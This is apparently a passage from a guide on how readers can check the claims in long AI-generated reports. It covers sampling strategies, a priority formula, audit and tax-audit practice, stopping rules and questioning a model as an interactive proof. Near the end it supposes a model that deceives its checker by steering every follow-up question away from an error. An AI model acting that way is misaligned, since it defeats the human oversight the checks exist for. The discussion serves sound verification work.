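A 50% chance of containing no false claims is far too generous a starting assumption for a long AI report. If the reader starts at 5%, a report that passes a check that three-quarters of faulty reports would fail still has only a 17% chance of containing none. "No false claims anywhere" is therefore a poor standard for a long document. Vets choose a level of infection that would matter and ask how likely their tests are to detect it. A reader can similarly decide before checking how many errors, or which kinds, would make the report unusable.

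Choosing claims at random is safe but often inefficient. Suppose a report with 80 claims has two errors, and each has a 75% chance of being among the 20 claims that combine several sources. A perfect check of those 20 misses both errors about 6% of the time, if their positions are independent, while a perfect check of 20 random claims misses both 56% of the time. The predictive value is 0.94 for the targeted check and 0.64 for the random one. But the higher figure depends on the reader being right about where errors occur, and if those 20 claims are no more likely to be wrong than the rest, checking them is no better than a random check.

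The worst method is probably to read one section closely and skip the others. In a report with ten sections of 40 claims each and eight errors in total, a perfect check of one section has a 43% chance of finding no errors if they are scattered. If all eight are in the same section, as can happen when one bad source is used for several claims, that chance rises to 90%. Checking 40 claims picked at random from the whole report has a 43% chance of finding no errors in either case.

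Finally, a pass counts a wrong street name the same as a wrong recommendation. The simplest remedy is to group the claims by importance and calculate a separate value for each group.

### Which claims to check first

A reader with fixed hours should spend them where each minute prevents the most harm. This gives a rule for ranking claims:

priority = (chance of error × harm if it stands × detection rate) ÷ minutes needed

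The product in brackets is the harm a check is expected to prevent. The table applies the rule to the Eastmere report, using invented numbers. The harm scale is arbitrary, with a wrong date counting as 1.

| Claim | Chance of error | Harm | Detection rate | Minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Transport Office's document reports a 40% fall | 10% | 20 | 90% | 4 | 0.45 |
| The closures caused the fall | 30% | 50 | 50% | 30 | 0.25 |
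| The scheme cost less than one set of traffic lights | 20% | 10 | 80% | 10 | 0.16 |
| Nine other towns copied Eastmere | 40% | 5 | 60% | 40 | 0.03 |
| The closures began in 2021 | 2% | 1 | 95% | 1 | 0.02 |

The claim about nine towns is the most likely to be wrong but comes fourth, because an error in it would do little harm and would take a long time to find. The date comes last, although it takes only a minute to check and an express check would have started with it.

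Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely, but rough estimates are often enough. The estimates for the traffic lights would have to be five times too high before the nine towns ranked above them.

Skipping an item on the list to make time for a longer check can sometimes prevent more harm than working down the list in order. With exactly 30 minutes, a reader who starts at the top checks the document, has too little time left for the causal claim, and goes on to the cost and the date. These three checks prevent about 3.4 units of expected harm, while spending all 30 minutes on the causal claim would prevent 7.5. Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem, and it matters mainly when one check would take up a large part of the available time.

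Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose a similar formula that uses a measure of how easily a reviewer could correct the error in place of the detection rate. They tested it on 720 short answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Nearly every answer reviewed was wrong, whether they ranked answers by the chance of error alone or by their formula. But ranking by the chance of error led to about 43 corrections, while ranking by their formula led to 102.

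But in the run that Park and colleagues broke down by type of error, their ranking left unreviewed all 60 answers that stretched a finding beyond its proper scope, because such errors are hard to correct. Weighted by severity, the wrong answers it left unreviewed were worse overall than those left by the simpler ranking. The researchers also assigned the scores for severity and ease of correction, and software made the corrections by rule. A formula that rewards easy corrections puts wrong numbers ahead of overstated conclusions, as an express check does. Someone deciding whether to act on a report benefits from learning that its conclusion is overstated even if they can't write a better one, so the detection rate is the better choice for them.

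### How auditors use the size of an amount

Auditors can use a payment's size as a measure of harm, because a mistake in a large payment usually matters more than one in a small payment. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) sets out standard ways for national authorities to audit spending from EU funds. One is monetary unit sampling, in which a payment's chance of selection is proportional to its size.

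Suppose a programme has spent €1 million and the auditors will examine 36 payments. One payment was for €300,000, and the remaining €700,000 went out in payments of less than €20,000. The auditors always examine the large one. To choose the other 35, they divide €700,000 by 35 to get an interval of €20,000. They number the euros in the small payments from 1 to 700,000, pick a random euro from the first 20,000, and examine the payment that contains it and the payments that contain every 20,000th euro after it. A payment of €5,000 has a one in four chance of selection, and one of €500 has a one in forty chance.

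A reader could do the same with harm scores in place of euros. That would be laborious for 400 claims, but a simpler method keeps most of the benefit. The reader checks every claim that could change the decision by itself, then samples the rest at random. The PCAOB standard recommends much the same for auditors. They should examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, such as one whose misstatement could by itself exceed the amount they can tolerate. When they sample from the other items, each should have some chance of selection.

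The standard also warns that an auditor can't find unrecorded sales by sampling the recorded ones. The auditor has to start from another source, such as shipping documents, and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts. Similarly, no sample of a report's claims, however large, would reveal the omitted fact that injuries had fallen just as fast in the rest of Eastmere.

### A report with 400 claims

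Suppose a report contains 400 claims, eight of them false. The reader has time to check 100 claims and has a 70% chance of detecting a false claim when checking it. Sixty of the claims are high-stakes, meaning the decision depends on them, and three of those are false. The other five false claims are among the remaining 340.

On average, a random sample of 100 claims will contain two false ones, and the reader will catch 1.4 of them. About one time in five, the reader will catch none. A better plan is to check all 60 high-stakes claims and 40 chosen at random from the rest.

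| False claims caught on average | 100 random checks | 60 high-stakes and 40 random checks |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, out of 3 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Other, out of 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Total, out of 8 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The second plan finds four times as many high-stakes errors. It still leaves 5.5 false claims in the report on average, but only about one of them is high-stakes. The reader also has to skim the whole report to pick out the 60, and would lose part of the benefit by choosing badly.

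A clean result means very different things for the two groups. If three of the 60 high-stakes claims are false, the chance of missing all three is 2.7% (0.3³), assuming the misses are independent. If three false claims and none were equally likely before the check, a clean result raises the probability of none to 0.97. If the alternative is a single false claim, which is more likely to go unnoticed, that probability rises only to 0.77.

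The 40 random checks are much weaker evidence. With five false claims among the other 340, they find nothing about 65% of the time:

(1 − 0.7 × 40/340)⁵ ≈ 0.65

A pass therefore raises a probability of 0.5 only to 0.61. If 40 checks find no false claims, the unchecked claims are unlikely to include 35 or more false ones, but they could still include 20.

The best argument for these 40 random checks is that the reader has no other way to judge how bad the unchecked part is. If a second person instead reread 40 of the high-stakes claims, they would find another 0.42 errors on average, as long as the two readers' mistakes were independent. That is as many errors as the random checks find, and the errors would be more serious. Two readers often miss the same errors, so the true gain would be smaller, but the choice is still close if the only aim is to remove harm.

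### Why some checks should stay random

A ranking can direct a checker only towards errors that somebody expected. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways of choosing which of an AI model's answers to financial questions a person should review. When the person could review 20% of the answers, rankings that used only the model's answers and stated probabilities caught 7% to 25% of its confident mistakes. Picking answers at random would have caught 20% on average. Programs that read the model's internal activity caught 26% to 40%, but someone who has only the finished report can't run them.

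The American tax agency, the IRS, has run the two kinds of check as separate programmes. It audits some tax returns because they look suspicious, and about 15,000 a year that it draws at random from groups of taxpayers. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the agency uses only the random audits to estimate how much tax people underpay and to train the model that scores returns for risk. The random audits also turn up new kinds of evasion, which a model trained on the old kinds could miss.

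Henderson and colleagues used data from random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate other ways of choosing which tax returns to audit. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in plenty of money but gave badly biased estimates of total underpayment. Adding even a few random audits greatly reduced the bias, though it didn't guarantee an unbiased estimate. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers and skip known problems. The first objection doesn't apply to checking claims in a report, which takes only the checker's time.

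Estimates can stay unbiased even when some items are more likely to be picked than others, provided that every item has a known chance and each error counts in inverse proportion to it. In the 400-claim report, the reader checks every high-stakes claim, so an error there counts once. An ordinary claim has a 40 in 340 chance, so an error there counts 8.5 times. Dividing the total by the detection rate allows for missed errors:

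estimated false claims = (high-stakes errors found + 8.5 × other errors found) ÷ 0.7

This gives eight on average, which is the true number, but it can be far off in any single report because the reader will usually find either no ordinary errors or one.

A reader who often receives reports from the same system can pool the random checks and get a much better estimate of its usual error rate, but that estimate becomes outdated as the system changes. *The Verification Tax* (2026), a mathematical study of auditing AI, estimates how long a measurement of a model's calibration (the match between its confidence and its accuracy) remains valid by dividing the tolerable change by the rate of change. If the same calculation is used for error rates, a reader who can tolerate a change of two percentage points would need new checks after four months if the error rate shifts by half a point a month.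 A new version of the model could make the old figures useless immediately.

Random checks can also test software that has checked every claim. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a method for auditing AI-produced research in which the same AI writes formal versions of the claims, translates them back and does the audit. If the AI misreads a claim the same way each time, nothing in the process will show the error. The paper suggests repeating the audit on a sample with a different model or a human reviewer.

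### What to do when a check finds errors

Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should project the errors in a sample onto all the items it was drawn from. An auditor who examines 50 of 1,000 items and finds $3,000 in overstatements should assume about $60,000 in total, add any errors from the items examined in full, and compare the sum with the tolerable amount. In the 400-claim report, a single error among the 40 random claims would imply about 12 among the 340, after allowing for the detection rate, so it would be a mistake to correct that one error and accept the rest.

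Twelve is only a rough estimate, but it helps to decide whether a full check is worthwhile. Suppose that each check takes four minutes. A check of a claim pays for itself if:

harm of an undetected error > minutes needed ÷ (chance of error × detection rate)

Harm is also measured in minutes here, so an error that would waste a day's work counts as 480. If five of the 340 claims are false, checking them all is worthwhile only if the average error would do more than about six and a half hours of harm. If 12 are false, the threshold falls to about two hours and forty minutes. Finding an error is therefore a reason to extend the check if mistakes would do a lot of harm, but it may not be if they would do little.

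Auditors also have a rough threshold for when to stop relying on a sample. In the standard's example, with 60 items and a tolerable rate of 5%, two or more faults make the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% too high. The standard doesn't specify what to conclude from exactly one fault. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain at most one fault about 19% of the time, so finding one is inconclusive and it is sensible to check more items.

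The cause of an error can matter more than the number of errors. The standard says that fraud ordinarily calls for broader consideration than an honest mistake, and that auditors should ask how an error relates to the rest of their work. A misread date probably affects one sentence. An invented reference is a reason to look up every reference, which is quick. If a wrong comparison supports the main recommendation, the reader can reject the report without checking the other 399 claims.

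Even a clean check may not justify relying on a report. Bańka and Chudziak give a threshold for the predictive value of a pass, in which L is the loss from accepting an unreliable document and V is the gain from accepting a reliable one:

accept if the value is at least L ÷ (V + L)

If the loss would be four times the gain, the value has to be at least 0.8. At 19 times the gain, it has to be at least 0.95, which a partial check of a long report will hardly ever reach. Meletis and colleagues describe a related approach, in which the best amount of testing minimises the cost of the tests plus the expected cost of what they miss. They admit the second cost is hard to predict.

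A long run without errors is a misleading reason to stop checking a ranked list, where errors become rarer further down. Researchers who screen thousands of papers for a literature review face the same problem, since software puts the most relevant papers first. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) shows that even when few of the unread papers are relevant, the number missed can be large if many papers are unread. If 2% are relevant, a researcher who stops will miss six papers when 300 are unread and 60 when 3,000 are unread.

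Callaghan and Müller-Hansen recommend stopping the ranked search at some point, drawing papers at random from the rest, and calculating how likely the result would be if too many relevant papers remained. Suppose someone checking a report has found six errors in the 100 most suspicious of its 400 claims, and wants to be fairly sure that these are at least 60% of all the errors. They would be less than 60% if five or more errors remained among the other 300 claims. If five remained, a random sample would have to include 135 of those claims to have less than a 5% chance of containing no errors, assuming the checker misses nothing. A ranking finds errors quickly, but showing that few remain can take nearly as long as a full check. In Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's tests, which aimed to find 95% of the relevant papers, the method saved only 17% of the work on average.

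### What questioning the model adds

A reader of an AI report can ask the model where a number came from, or why one claim follows from another. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses when such a conversation gives good reason to believe a claim. It draws on interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying.

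In their scheme, an answer that merely clarifies something counts for nothing. A check counts only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim however the model responds. The reader begins with an evidence value of 1 and, after each passed check, divides it by the highest chance that a false claim would have had of passing:

chance of passing = 1 − (chance that the reader carries out the check correctly × chance that a correct check exposes the error)

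To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, the reader accepts a claim only when the value reaches 20, and rejects it at the first failed check.

The main example is a model-generated claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The schedule has to meet 100 requirements, such as no overlap between two sessions with the same speaker. If one requirement fails, a randomly chosen check has a 1% chance of covering it, so an organiser who carries out 90% of checks correctly has a 0.9% chance of noticing the failure on each check. Each passed check multiplies the evidence for the claim by only about 1.009. Multiplying it by 20 would take 332 passed checks, and the organiser can make only 20.

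That number makes partial checking look worse than it is, because the organiser draws from the full list every time and so checks some requirements repeatedly. Checking each requirement once would leave a 10% chance of missing the conflict. Rechecking 56 of them would bring that chance below 5% if the organiser's mistakes were independent, for a total of 156 checks, which is still far more than 20.

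Zhang and colleagues also allow the organiser to follow up suspicious answers, as long as a fixed share of the checks remains random. If only one check in five is random, the requirement rises from 332 passes to 1,663, because the follow-ups add nothing to the guarantee. The model's answers can influence what the organiser asks next, so in the worst case the model steers every follow-up away from the conflict, as Relotius steered his checker. If the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, follow-ups may well find more errors than random checks, but they still can't support a guarantee.

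Questioning helps more when it breaks one hard check into several easy ones. Suppose a model has multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers). Recalculating the product by hand would be slow and error-prone. The reader can instead pick a random string of zeros and ones, multiply it by the model's product and, separately, by the two original matrices in turn, and compare the results. A wrong product gives a mismatch at least half the time, so it has at most about a 3% chance of passing five checks, each with a new random string.

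This works because an error anywhere in the product is likely to affect the comparison. But most errors in a report affect nothing else. If the Eastmere report has the wrong number of streets, its other claims would look the same if the number were right. The model can make every check faster by citing the page and table behind each claim, but it can't reduce the number of checks.

Surviving a round of questions is not, by itself, reliable evidence that an answer is correct. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, one AI model answered exam questions and a second, weaker one challenged its answers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones without any change. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of correct answers and 32% of wrong ones. A stronger pair of models did better on the same exam,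 accepting 73% of correct answers and 37% of wrong ones. No people took part, and the AI questioner didn't follow the rule about evidence. But the results suggest that a reader who knows too little about a subject to check the answers may gain nothing from asking for them.
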